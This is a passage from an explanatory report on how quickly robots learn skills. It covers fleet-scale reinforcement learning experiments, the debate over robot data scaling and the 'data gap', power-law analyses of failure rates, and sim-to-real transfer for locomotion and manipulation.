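The number of failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of robots, from 59 with 4 robots to 2 with 96. The gain from 16 robots to 96 is too large to be luck in the trials. The gains from 32 to 64 and from 64 to 96 are less certain because the intervals overlap. The intervals also account only for luck in the trials, not for the possibility that a second training run with the same number of robots would have produced a better or worse policy.

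These results do not give a parallel speed-up, because the team measured how good each policy became rather than how long it took to reach a fixed level. The 96-robot fleet had six times the experience of the 16-robot fleet. Finding the speed-up would require running 16 robots six times as long, for about 41 hours of operation, to see whether they also reached 98.3%. They might not, because Yu and colleagues evaluated each policy once training had converged, which suggests that the smaller fleets had stopped improving at a lower level. If so, running the smaller fleets for longer would not have produced the improvement that came from adding robots.

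Training with a small fleet sometimes made policies worse. With eight robots, the policies for phone packing and stool assembly both ended below their starting performance, although differences of that size could be due to chance. The drops with four robots on phone packing and two on a phone-charging task were much too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues suspect that a few robots do not produce enough different successes to match all the ways the policy fails. In such cases, a speed-up over one robot has no clear meaning, because one robot might never reach the target.

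Fleet size affected learning from human corrections differently. On phone packing, coaching reached 32.5% success with four robots, 65.0% with eight and only 67.5% with sixteen. On stool assembly, success was 80.0% with both four and eight robots but fell to 63.3% with sixteen. Flower arranging and clothes folding kept improving up to eight robots, the largest fleet coached on those tasks. As one possible explanation, Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots at once. If so, adding robots without adding skilled operators would not have helped.

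### Waiting for the slowest robot

The 96-robot run took one working day, from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break for lunch. In just under seven hours of operation, the fleet made 9,834 attempts over about 660 robot-hours. One robot running day and night would have needed nearly four weeks to operate for as many hours.

Network failures, flat batteries, joint faults and other problems interrupted 22 of the robots, and a new fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its robot-hours to these faults, because the software restarted the affected robots while the others kept working. A design that stops every robot whenever one fails can work for a dozen robots but fail badly for a thousand. Yu and colleagues calculated that if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, 96 robots would have lost about 31% of their time and 1,024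 robots would have lost 83%.

Strict rounds, in which each policy update waits for every robot to finish its next attempt, would have been even more wasteful. When the team replayed the day's records under that rule, the fleet made only a third as many attempts. A robot typically started a new attempt every 4.1 minutes, but a round would have lasted 9.3 minutes because every robot would have had to wait for the slowest attempt or the longest pause. Continuous updating avoids this delay because robots keep practicing with a slightly old policy while the learner prepares the next one. This overlap also makes it less clear what counts as a dependent round.

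Some dependence remains. Yu and colleagues sent new policies to the robots every 500 training steps. If a run lasted the full 10,000 steps of its learning-rate schedule, the robots received about 20 policies in the day, or roughly one every 20 minutes. In the time model from the theory section, that would make R about 20 and d about 20 minutes, for a task the robots could already do most of the time.

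With 16 robots, the team also tried updating every 1,500 steps, which gave 80.0% success, and every 100 steps, which gave 75.0%, compared with 86.7% for every 500. The gap between 500 and 1,500 is within the range of chance, but the gap between 500 and 100 is less likely to be. Yu and colleagues suggest that very frequent updates leave too little time to gather experience with each policy. A larger fleet gathers the same amount sooner, so it might be able to use shorter rounds, which might shorten the whole run, but the team did not test this.

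Sending data and policies between the robots and the learner adds little to the wait. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with 16 AgiBot robots in which the median delay was 41 seconds for an attempt to reach the learner and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach the robots. Attempts at the longer tasks lasted three to five minutes, so the physical work took most of the time.

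### Better methods in place of more robots

Wang and colleagues kept the number of robots fixed and trained one policy on eight tasks at once. Four robots practiced four kinds of grocery restocking, and three robots were assigned to each of four longer jobs: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. For the longer jobs, the score counts each step separately, with half credit for a step that needed a second try, so it overstates how often the robot completed the whole job cleanly.

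The experiment shows one policy learning several skills in the same four hours, but not how the number of robots affects speed. It also shows how much the learning method contributes. Before the robots began to practice, Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to 652.5 hours of existing recordings, which included failures and deliberate exploration of mistakes. That step alone raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88, and practice raised it to 0.95. On the longer jobs, the two steps contributed about equally, raising the score from 0.68 to 0.79 and then to 0.91.

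Performance also depended heavily on the part of the system that judges how promising a situation is. Wang and colleagues' version predicts a range of possible outcomes. When they replaced it with one that predicts a single number and changed nothing else, the score on the longer jobs after practice fell from 0.91 to 0.78. RECAP, which the team adapted to all eight tasks, averaged 0.85 after two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. It used twice as much practice as the new method but learned from fewer of the old recordings.

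In the phone-packing experiment, Yu and colleagues tested RLT, a method that leaves the starting policy unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust its actions. With heavy human correction, one robot reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts. The fleet method needed 16 robots to do about as well. On phone charging, however, RLT reached 75.8% with one robot, while the fleet method reached 90.0% with four. Human help and a better algorithm can replace some robots on some tasks, so a speed-up measured for one method may not hold for another.

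RECAP itself did worse in that experiment, scoring 75.0% on phone packing, slightly below the starting policy. But Yu and colleagues gave it only one round of improvement, and Amin and colleagues designed it for several.

### What people and earlier training supplied

Every robot in these recent experiments already had some skill when practice began. For phone packing, training on demonstrations alone produced a policy that succeeded in 1.7% of trials. Coaching across several fleets raised that to 79.2%, and the day of practice with 96 robots raised it to 98.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the robots began to learn from their own attempts, and the seven hours of operation exclude the time spent on that earlier training. Practice then removed more than nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Pan and colleagues likewise found that policies with more pre-training performed better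 both before and after the same practice.

The tasks were also familiar to people, who had chosen them, demonstrated them and written down what counted as success. Demonstrations can remove much of the waiting in a long task, so the speed-up measured on phone packing is weak evidence of the speed-up to expect on a skill that nobody can demonstrate.

Human labor grew with the fleet even without coaching. In the 96-robot run, operators had to judge 24 attempts a minute and reset the scene after each one. A thousand robots at the same pace would need 250 judgments and resets a minute. Outside the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving on average, and many of the pauses were for resets. Automating the judging and resets would make the fleet more productive and cheaper to run.

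All three 2026 experiments used AgiBot robots and involved AgiBot researchers, and each used only one model of robot. Yu and colleagues showed that a policy can transfer between copies of the same machine by testing it on two robots not used in training. Their test does not show how much a fleet would gain from experience on robots with different arms, hands or cameras, or from robots spread over thousands of homes and factories.

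None of these experiments tested thousands of robots. Computing need not be an early obstacle, because the 96-robot fleet had 48 cloud processors and its attempts used roughly a sixth of its data link's capacity. But phone packing could not show what a thousand robots would add, because only two of 120 trials failed with 96 robots. A useful test would need a skill that takes a hundred robots several weeks to learn. A team could then see whether a thousand robots learn it in days or spend most of their time waiting for the next policy.

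## Studies of how robot skill grows with hours of data

The AgiBot robots began practicing with policies already trained on recorded demonstrations, which people can collect entirely in parallel. If robots could learn most of what they need from such recordings, the calendar time to learn a skill would depend mainly on how many hours of recordings it requires and how many people are recording.

### The 100,000-year data gap

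The best-known estimate of the hours required comes from Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) starts from the training data of a large vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and words and answers in words. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all of that data. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had gathered in under a year. At one year of recordings per calendar year, a robot dataset of the same size as the model's would take about 100,000 years to collect.

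The assumed rate was soon out of date. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a robotics company's announcement, reported collecting over 10,000 new hours of data a week, or about 60 years of experience per calendar year. At that rate, closing the gap of a hundred thousand years, or about 877 million hours, would take about 1,700 years. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had already exceeded the assumed rate by collecting 22 years of package-sorting data in four years.

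A wait of 1,700 years would still rule out a fast takeoff, but that figure is based on the number of people and devices one company had at work that month, and both can grow. The largest collections now hold about a million hours each, compared with a gap of 877 million. According to an Epoch AI figure that Potter cites, the datasets used to train language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, a collection of a million hours would grow to 877 million in about five years. To grow that much in one year, it would have to double about every five weeks.

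The target of 877 million hours is less reliable than the rate, because it depends on how fast people read, which has no obvious connection with how much a robot learns from an hour of folding. Yao Maoqing, who heads the Chinese data company Maniformer, made a similar conversion in KrASIA's *What happens when a robotics company decides to build*, but used speaking speed instead of reading speed. Assuming 100 trillion tokens of training data for GPT-5, three-quarters of a word per token and 150 words a minute, Yao got ten billion hours (the exact product is 8.3 billion). That is roughly ten times Goldberg's figure, and none of the difference comes from assumptions about robots.

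A robot may need far fewer hours of data than the reading time. Much of what a language model learns, such as French grammar or the dates of battles, is useless for folding laundry. Many robot models also start from a trained vision-language model, so they can recognize a sock before training on any robot data.

But a robot may also need more data. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that physical conditions multiply rather than add, so data that cover every mug and every kind of lighting may not cover every mug in every kind of lighting. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* uses 18 numbers to describe the position of a two-armed mobile robot and six more for each nearby object. With only ten possible values for each number, one object allows 10²⁴ arrangements and five allow 10⁴⁸. No fleet could try more than a tiny fraction of these, so a household robot has to generalize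 from a small sample. The size of the internet is a poor guide to how big that sample must be.

*Science Robotics* published Goldberg's article alongside a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Goldberg gives an argument for each side. The argument in favor is AI researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods with enough data have overtaken the best systems that experts designed by hand. Generalist takes this side, writing in a heading of its announcement that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The argument against is that robot data is scarce and that handling objects leaves little room for error. An inaccuracy of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

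Goldberg expects Sutton to be right eventually, but doubts that the public and investors will wait. The article proposes combining learned models with older engineering, such as motion planning and modules that engineers can test separately, so that robots can start useful work soon and collect data as they work. Goldberg disagrees with Sutton's followers mainly about timing, which is also what matters for takeoff.

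### Recording people instead of robots

People can collect data without a robot by using their hands or a handheld gripper while cameras and motion sensors record the movement. Software then reconstructs the path of each hand or gripper. The number of people, rather than the number of robots, therefore limits how much data can be collected.

Collections have grown quickly with these methods. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025, when it introduced its GEN-0 model. It had over 500,000 by April 2026, when it introduced GEN-1, which implies it kept adding a little over 10,000 hours a week. Generalist pre-trained GEN-1 on recordings from wearable devices, without any robot data. O’Shei reports that NVIDIA's Human-1M corpus holds a million hours and that NVIDIA has released a tenth of it. Maniformer (2026) announced a million-hour collection of its own in August 2026. About half came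 from head cameras alone, 350,000 hours from head cameras with wrist sensors, and 150,000 from handheld grippers.

Companies have so far collected less data than they planned. *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck* (Hu, 2026) reports that Maniformer aimed to produce tens of millions of hours of data in 2026. By the end of August, its total was a little over one million hours.

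*具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (胡, 2026), an article in Chinese by the same reporter, shows why recording takes so much labor. It describes a collection centre in Beijing where operators work shifts of about eight hours in replica homes, shops and factories. They record for about six of those hours, because they also have to set out props and tidy up, and three rounds of quality checks leave three to four usable hours. The centre has over 150 robots and over 100 robot-free devices, and can produce 180,000 hours of data a year. That is at most 720 hours per machine, or 8% of the hours in a year, about what one shift a day would yield.

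At 3.5 usable hours a shift and 250 shifts a year, one person records 875 hours of data a year, so closing Goldberg's gap of 877 million hours in one year would take roughly a million people. They would need perhaps fifty times as many devices as the 20,000 that Maniformer had delivered by August 2026. The project would be enormous, but the time needed to record the data would not make it impossible.

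Computers would then have to process the recordings. Generalist's training system for GEN-0 could process 6.85 years of experience per day, so one pass through GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data would take four and a half days. At the same speed, one pass through 100,000 years of data would take 40 years. More processors would shorten this, but only up to the largest useful batch size.

Robot-free capture also produces lower-quality data, because it leaves out the robot's own body and usually the forces involved. Maniformer's dataset includes some touch data, and the company puts the error in its reconstructed hand and gripper paths at under one centimetre. An error of that size may be acceptable for wiping a table but is large for plugging in a cable. Capture with handheld grippers loses less information than capture with bare hands, because the person is already working with robot-like fingers.

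Developers still have to add robot data after pre-training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model pre-trained on over 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. To turn it into a policy for robots, the team post-trained it on about 10,000 more hours, of which over 7,200 came from its own robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained on 50,000 hours of human video and then post-trained on robot data. It succeeded in 92% of trials in clean simulated scenes, but in 69% when the scenes varied at random.

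### What the scaling tests measured

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. To find one for GEN-0, Generalist pre-trained copies of the model on different amounts of data, gave them all the same post-training on 16 sets of tasks, and tested how well they predicted the next motion in recordings they had not seen. The results followed a power law:

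$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

L is the prediction error on a task, D is the amount of pre-training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. More data reduced the error on all 16 sets. The formula implies that error would keep falling towards zero as the data grew, though real tasks may well have a minimum error above zero.

The benefit of more data also depended on model size. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with more data. Testing only the small models might therefore have led to the conclusion that more data was useless.

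Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete its task. Prediction error is averaged over every moment of a recording, including easy moments when the arm moves through empty air, but a task can fail in the instant when the fingers close. A policy can also succeed but score badly because it moved past a cup on the left when the person in the recording moved past it on the right. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, found that prediction error did not reliably track success, so they counted successes instead.

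Generalist ran blind comparisons on real robots and found that more pre-training raised average success rates even when the models had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, which reached 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pre-training data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives more detail about success on real robots. Because computing power was limited, the team tested scaling on only 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data. It pre-trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then gave each version the same post-training. With the two smaller amounts, predictions on unseen recordings improved at first during training and then got worse, a sign that the model was memorizing its data.

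The robots then tried four household jobs, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were new to them. They succeeded in 26% of trials without pre-training on motions, 53% with 2,500 hours of data, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, while the last 10,000 added six. With the amount of data held fixed, success rose from 61% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 79% for one with 10 billion.

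Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, pre-trained their model, LingBot-VLA, on amounts of teleoperated data ranging from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, from nine kinds of two-armed robot. On 25 real-world tasks, success rose steadily with the amount of data and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours.

But even the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 17% of trials on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task for each type of robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 13%. The gap between these results and Xiaomi's 75% is probably due more to the tests than to the models. Xiaomi's four jobs also appeared in its post-training data, although in other rooms. About half of the basic actions in the 100-task benchmark were not among the 100 most common actions in LingBot-VLA's pre-training data.

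Wu and colleagues work for a robotics company, Robbyant, but their comparison is better controlled than most company reports. Every model learned from the same demonstrations and ran on the same robots in random order, for a total of 22,500 trials. Such thorough testing need not take long, because with a limit of three minutes per trial, the whole comparison took at most 1,125 robot-hours, or 45 hours on each of the team's 25 robots, not counting resets.

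### What it takes to halve the failures

A power law makes each further improvement more expensive than the last. The size of the increase depends on the exponent, which Xu and colleagues measured for a simulated robot arm pushing a square peg into a hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole as well as the number of demonstrations N, and found that the failure rate fell roughly in proportion to N^(−a). To halve the failures, a team must multiply the number of demonstrations by k, where

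$$k^{-a} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2^{1/a}$$

With a clearance of 10 mm, a was 0.72, so k is 2^(1.39), or 2.6. The table shows k for the other clearances, calculated the same way.

| Clearance | Exponent a | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

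Cutting the failure rate from 8% to 1% means halving it three times, which takes 18 times as many demonstrations for the loosest peg and over 50,000 times as many for the tightest.

Xu and colleagues then looked at how much data a given success rate requires as the tolerance P shrinks. The number of demonstrations followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where m and n are fitted constants and c is the finest tolerance the whole system can achieve. As P approaches c, the right-hand side grows without limit, and no amount of data is enough. For the standard setup, c was 2.35 mm. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm.

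Cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm, although they came from a program that succeeded less often. At 5 mm clearance, the original program succeeded about 98% of the time by nudging the peg into line before inserting it. The new program inserted the peg directly and failed about half the time. The team kept only the successes, which were easier to imitate because the same camera view was less likely to be paired with different motions. Near the limit, then, a better camera or clearer examples can achieve what millions of extra recordings could not, and engineers can make these changes without waiting for a fleet to collect more data.

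All of these experiments were run in simulation, with one training run for each combination of clearance and data volume, so the exact exponents may not hold on real machines. But the Xiaomi results also show that the amount of data needed rises steeply as failures become rarer. The failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. At that rate, each halving would take about ten times as much data, and going from 25% to 1% through pre-training alone would take some 40,000 times as much, or about 800 million hours.

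This result is close to Goldberg's gap by coincidence, and a few measurements cannot support a forecast so far beyond the tested range. The calculation also leaves out larger models, better methods and data for the specific task, which developers use to reach high success rates.

### Less data for each new task

The clearest benefit of large-scale pre-training is that robots now need far less data to learn a new task. The Xiaomi team taught its model four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, using an average of nine hours of data per task. The model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each model had only 40 trials, so the Xiaomi model's true success rate could be from about 60% to 86%.

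GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task. It succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones). GEN-0 averaged 64% on these tasks, and a version of GEN-0 without pre-training averaged 19%. The gain from 19% to 64% is better evidence for pre-training than the gain from 64% to 99%, because the two GEN-0 models used the same design. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist also changed its training methods and added reinforcement learning, so the extra hours of data may explain only part of the later gain.

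Generalist also filmed long runs without a failure, including 1,800 blocks packed in a row and 86 T-shirts folded in a row. If these runs were typical, the failure rate is below about 0.2% for the blocks and about 3.4% for the T-shirts, with 95% confidence. Generalist chose which tasks to show, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 fell short of 99% success on some of the tasks the team tried.

Phone packing is one task where human recordings might replace robot practice. AgiBot's fleet of 96 robots reached 98.3% after a day of practice, while GEN-1 reached 99% with half a million hours of human recordings and about an hour of robot data. The jobs were not equally hard, because AgiBot's robots had to fill and close a whole box, while GEN-1 put a phone into a case, which took 15.5 seconds.

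By August 2026, the amount of data required had fallen to minutes. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The team gave the model five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and made ten small adjustments to its parameters. The model then succeeded 83% of the time.

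In another test, Generalist left the model unchanged and placed a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its 30-second memory, much as a user might put an example in a chatbot's prompt. The robot succeeded 59% of the time. Generalist warns that skills learned this way are more brittle, and most paid work requires a success rate of 97% or more. Still, a robot that starts at 59% can immediately begin producing on-policy experience.

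Ten adjustments changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which Generalist takes as a sign that the model was mostly rearranging knowledge it already had. Learning has thus shifted from the individual task to the shared pre-training, which is slow. GEN-1.5 had been training continuously for over eight months, partly because the team chose to keep going for as long as the results improved. If every generation of robot models needed a run that long, only one generation could be trained per year.

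Nie and colleagues want to avoid retraining altogether, because each new skill requires more data, another training run and a check that the policy can still do everything it could before. They call this the "retraining tax". In their system, GPT-6 Astra turns each stage of a few demonstrations into a written, reusable skill, with its intended effect and a way to check it. In a new scene, the system works out the necessary motions from camera images. No model's parameters change. The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on four standard sets of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% when the team altered conditions such as the scene. If this works as well on real robots, a dependent round would no longer need retraining, though it would still need a physical trial.

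### Why variety counts for more than volume

Counting hours gives the thousandth demonstration of folding the same towel as much weight as the first. According to Xu and colleagues, the most systematic earlier study of the question found that robots handled unfamiliar places and objects better when they had trained with a greater number of different places and objects, and that this improvement again followed a power law. Adding more demonstrations in the same settings helped much less.

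Generalist likewise concluded from its experiments that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. It published a comparison of eight pre-training datasets, ranging from recordings of set tasks to recordings of people doing whatever they liked. The choice of dataset changed prediction error by only about 4 or 5%, and the comparison does not give the number of hours in each. It therefore shows that the mix of data has some effect, but not that diversity matters more than volume.

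A formula that statisticians use for surveys helps to explain why similar hours add so little. If N observations overlap, so that any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 1%, a thousand robots provide as much information as 91 independent ones, and ten thousand provide as much as 99. The formula strictly applies to estimating an average, so for robot learning it is only an illustration. But it shows how a fleet doing one job can stop learning anything new long before it stops collecting data. Sending the same robots to a thousand different workplaces would lower ρ and raise the ceiling.

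Ambi's 22 years of package-sorting data come to about 193,000 hours, nearly twice the size of Xiaomi's pre-training dataset. The data helped Ambi's machines learn the related job of stacking packages, but it is unlikely to help a robot learn to cook. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that this problem is inherent in commercial use. Customers want very high success rates, which are easiest to achieve by keeping the job narrow, and data from a narrow job is of little use for the next one. Driving is an exception because that single task is valuable enough to justify collecting vast amounts of data.

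Useful failures also become rarer as a robot improves. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time fails once in ten attempts, but at 99.9% it fails once in a thousand. A large fleet can compensate by making more attempts, if they are varied enough to reveal different faults. Even so, progress on one job can be slow. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* cites a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts, whose success rate took about four months to rise from 90.2% to 98%.

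Data from collection centres also lacks variety. Zhang Yufeng, the head of a Chinese robotics company, told Hu that the centres' replica rooms lack the randomness of real ones, and that operators move slowly because they have no production targets to meet. Xia Hualin, who runs the Beijing centre, said it was still unclear whether training on so much data would produce a good model.

Robots encounter more unexpected situations at real workplaces, but customers will accept them only once they are fairly competent. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, described bringing a robot to roughly 70 points out of 100 before installing it and raising it to 90 or more on the job. Going from the first trial to larger numbers of robots took several months with one parcel-sorting customer. Xi expects similar sites to take only weeks, because new robots will start with what earlier ones have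 learned.

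## Tests of policies trained in physics simulators

A robot in a physics simulator can practice faster than real time, which a robot at a workplace cannot do. The simulator uses the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects around it, along with the forces from the robot's motors, to calculate where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later. It repeats this calculation until the attempt ends, and often draws what the robot's cameras would see. A simulated fall breaks nothing, and the program can put the robot back on its feet instantly.

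### How simulators save time

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles by simulating 4,096 copies of it on one graphics processor (GPU). Each copy chose 50 actions per simulated second. After every 24 actions the program updated the policy using all the copies' experience, and it made 1,500 such updates:

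$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 24 \times 1{,}500}{50 \times 3{,}600} \approx 819 \text{ robot-hours}$$

Training took under 20 minutes, while earlier walking policies for rough ground had needed 12 to 120 hours.

The time saved came entirely from running many copies of the robot at once. A simulator can also run a single robot faster than real time if the physics is simple enough, but here each copy practiced for only 12 simulated minutes during the 20 real minutes of training. In principle, 4,096 real robots could have gathered the same experience in 12 minutes, but someone would have had to buy them all and pick them up whenever they fell.

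In the time model, simulation cuts d, the minimum length of a dependent round, as well as the time spent collecting experience. The training method used only experience from the latest policy, so its 1,500 updates had to happen one after another. Each round took at most 0.8 seconds. AgiBot's fleet of 96 real robots received a new policy roughly every 20 minutes, and at that pace 1,500 rounds would take about three weeks.

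Simulation can also reduce the number of rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that simulated attempts can restart from any saved state, so thousands of copies can practice the last step of a task before any of them has mastered the first.

Parallel practice has limits even in a simulator. Rudin and colleagues found that training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. When the amount of data per update is fixed, adding robots shortens the time each one practices between updates. Learning suffered when that time fell below about half a second, which was too short to connect an action with its consequences.

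### Matching the simulator to the real machine

Fast training in simulation is useful only if the learned skill also works on a real robot. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. Engineers have two main ways to reduce it.

System identification fits the simulator to measurements. Engineers send the same commands to the real robot and the simulated one, compare the motions, and adjust the simulator's settings ξ (masses, friction, motor delays) until the two agree as closely as possible:

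$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\lVert s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \right\rVert^2$$

Here s is the robot's state at each moment. The measurements require real trials, though usually far fewer than learning the skill itself would.

Domain randomization accepts that the fit will never be perfect. Each simulated robot gets different settings, drawn from a range p(ξ), and training looks for the policy π with the best average score J across all of them:

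$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

If the simulated conditions vary widely enough, the real robot falls within the range the policy was trained on. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained *SONIC*, NVIDIA's controller for humanoid robots, in simulations that varied the friction coefficient of surfaces between 0.3 and 1.6, moved the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 cm, and pushed the robot at random. A policy with a memory can also use its first few movements to estimate how slippery an object is.

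Randomization matters a great deal for vision. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network on simulated images to estimate which way a cube was facing. Without randomization, the network's error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones, which was low enough for the network to be usable.

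The choice of randomization ranges can matter as much as whether to randomize at all. The table includes results from OpenAI's robot hand, which had to turn a block to up to 50 target positions in a row, and from *DexSim2Real* (2026), which uses a large pre-trained model to tune the randomization.

| Task | How the team varied the simulator | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a block | Ranges set by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 of 50 | 2.7 of 50 |
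| Turning a block | Ranges widened automatically, 14 days | 40.5 of 50 | 13.3 of 50 |
| Turning a block | Ranges widened automatically, largest run | 46.7 of 50 | 32.0 of 50 |
| Pick and place | Basic randomization | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Pick and place | Tuned by a pre-trained model | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking | Basic randomization | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Stacking | Tuned by a pre-trained model | 93.1% | 85.7% |

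The two 14-day policies for the block scored almost the same in simulation, but one did five times as well on the real hand. OpenAI ran only ten real trials per policy, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a good score in simulation is weak evidence that a policy will transfer well.

### Walking and whole-body motion

Transfer works best for moving the robot's own body. Luo and colleagues trained their controller to imitate 611 hours of recorded human movement, including dancing, crawling and martial arts. They used 128 GPUs, each running 4,096 simulated robots, and updated the controller 50,000 times. The same calculation as for ANYmal gives about 400 years of practice in seven days. Each of the half a million simulated robots practiced for under seven hours that week, or at about 4% of real-time speed.

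The team then tested 124 motions once each. All 124 succeeded in simulation and 123 succeeded on a real humanoid, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 96% to nearly 100%. The average position error across the body rose only from 22.3 mm in simulation to 25.7 mm on the robot. Error in the upper body barely changed, from 21.8 mm to 22.2 mm, but error at the feet rose from 29.0 mm to 53.7 mm. The simulator was much less accurate for the limbs that hit the ground than for those that moved through air.

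A policy trained in simulation can control a robot that it never encountered in training. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) generated about 1,000 robot designs with two, four or six legs and trained a separate walking policy for each. This took two trillion simulated steps, or five days on 160 GPUs. Training a single policy to imitate those for 817 of the designs took another week. Without further training, the single policy made two commercial robots walk, neither of which it had trained on. The four-legged robot crossed cobblestones and grass, and kept walking when the team restricted one knee. The humanoid stepped sideways more slowly than in simulation.

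A manufacturer could therefore have a walking policy ready before it builds the first robot of a new design, which would remove one delay in an industrial explosion. The method is less mature for humanoids. Their results were still improving with every training design the team added, whereas the results for four- and six-legged robots levelled off at around 100 designs.

### Picking up and placing objects

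Most paid work also requires robots to handle objects. The strongest evidence that simulation alone can teach this well, which few roboticists expected until recently, is *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2. Scripted planners with access to the exact state of each simulated scene produced 1.7 million demonstrations of picking up, placing and opening things. The team varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, and trained a model called MolmoBot on the results without any real robot data. In 120 real-world pick-and-place trials, with rooms and objects new to the robot, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded 39.2% of the time in the same trials.

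Part of that advantage came from MolmoBot's newer design. When the team trained a copy of the older π0 design on the simulated data, it succeeded in 46.5% of trials. That is still slightly better than π0.5, even though the data contained no real robots.

Generating the dataset's 5,704 hours of robot experience took about 6,500 GPU-hours. Each GPU produced data slightly slower than real time, partly because setting up scenes took half the computing time and the team threw away failed attempts. But a human operator produces only about 20 minutes of usable demonstrations per hour, so one GPU produced as much as 2.6 operators. At that rate, 114,000 GPUs could fill Goldberg's "data gap" of 877 million hours in one year. The team estimates that each hour of data costs $2 to $5, so the total would be $1.8 billion to $4.4 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Recording that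 many hours from people would take about a million workers.

However, those hours would contain only tasks that a planner can already solve and a simulator can accurately represent, so they would not teach a robot everything it needs to know. More demonstrations improved MolmoBot's ability to pick things up, but a greater variety of simulated rooms made little difference. Opening doors was much harder than picking up objects. A specialist version succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but in real rooms it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults interfered with the real-world trials, so the true gap may be smaller.

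Success rates in other tests varied widely. The policy in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) receives the shapes and positions of objects instead of camera images, and it succeeded in 21 of 24 trials on real arms. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best model trained only on simulated data averaged 25% success. It placed a banana on a plate in four of ten trials but hung a mug on a rack in only one of ten. The tasks were also difficult in simulation, with roughly the same order of difficulty, so the simulator accounts for only part of the failures.

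Humanoids that must walk to an object and then grasp it fall in between. *FetchMan* (2026) reports 73.3% success on a real humanoid with a policy trained only in simulation.

### Turning objects within the hand

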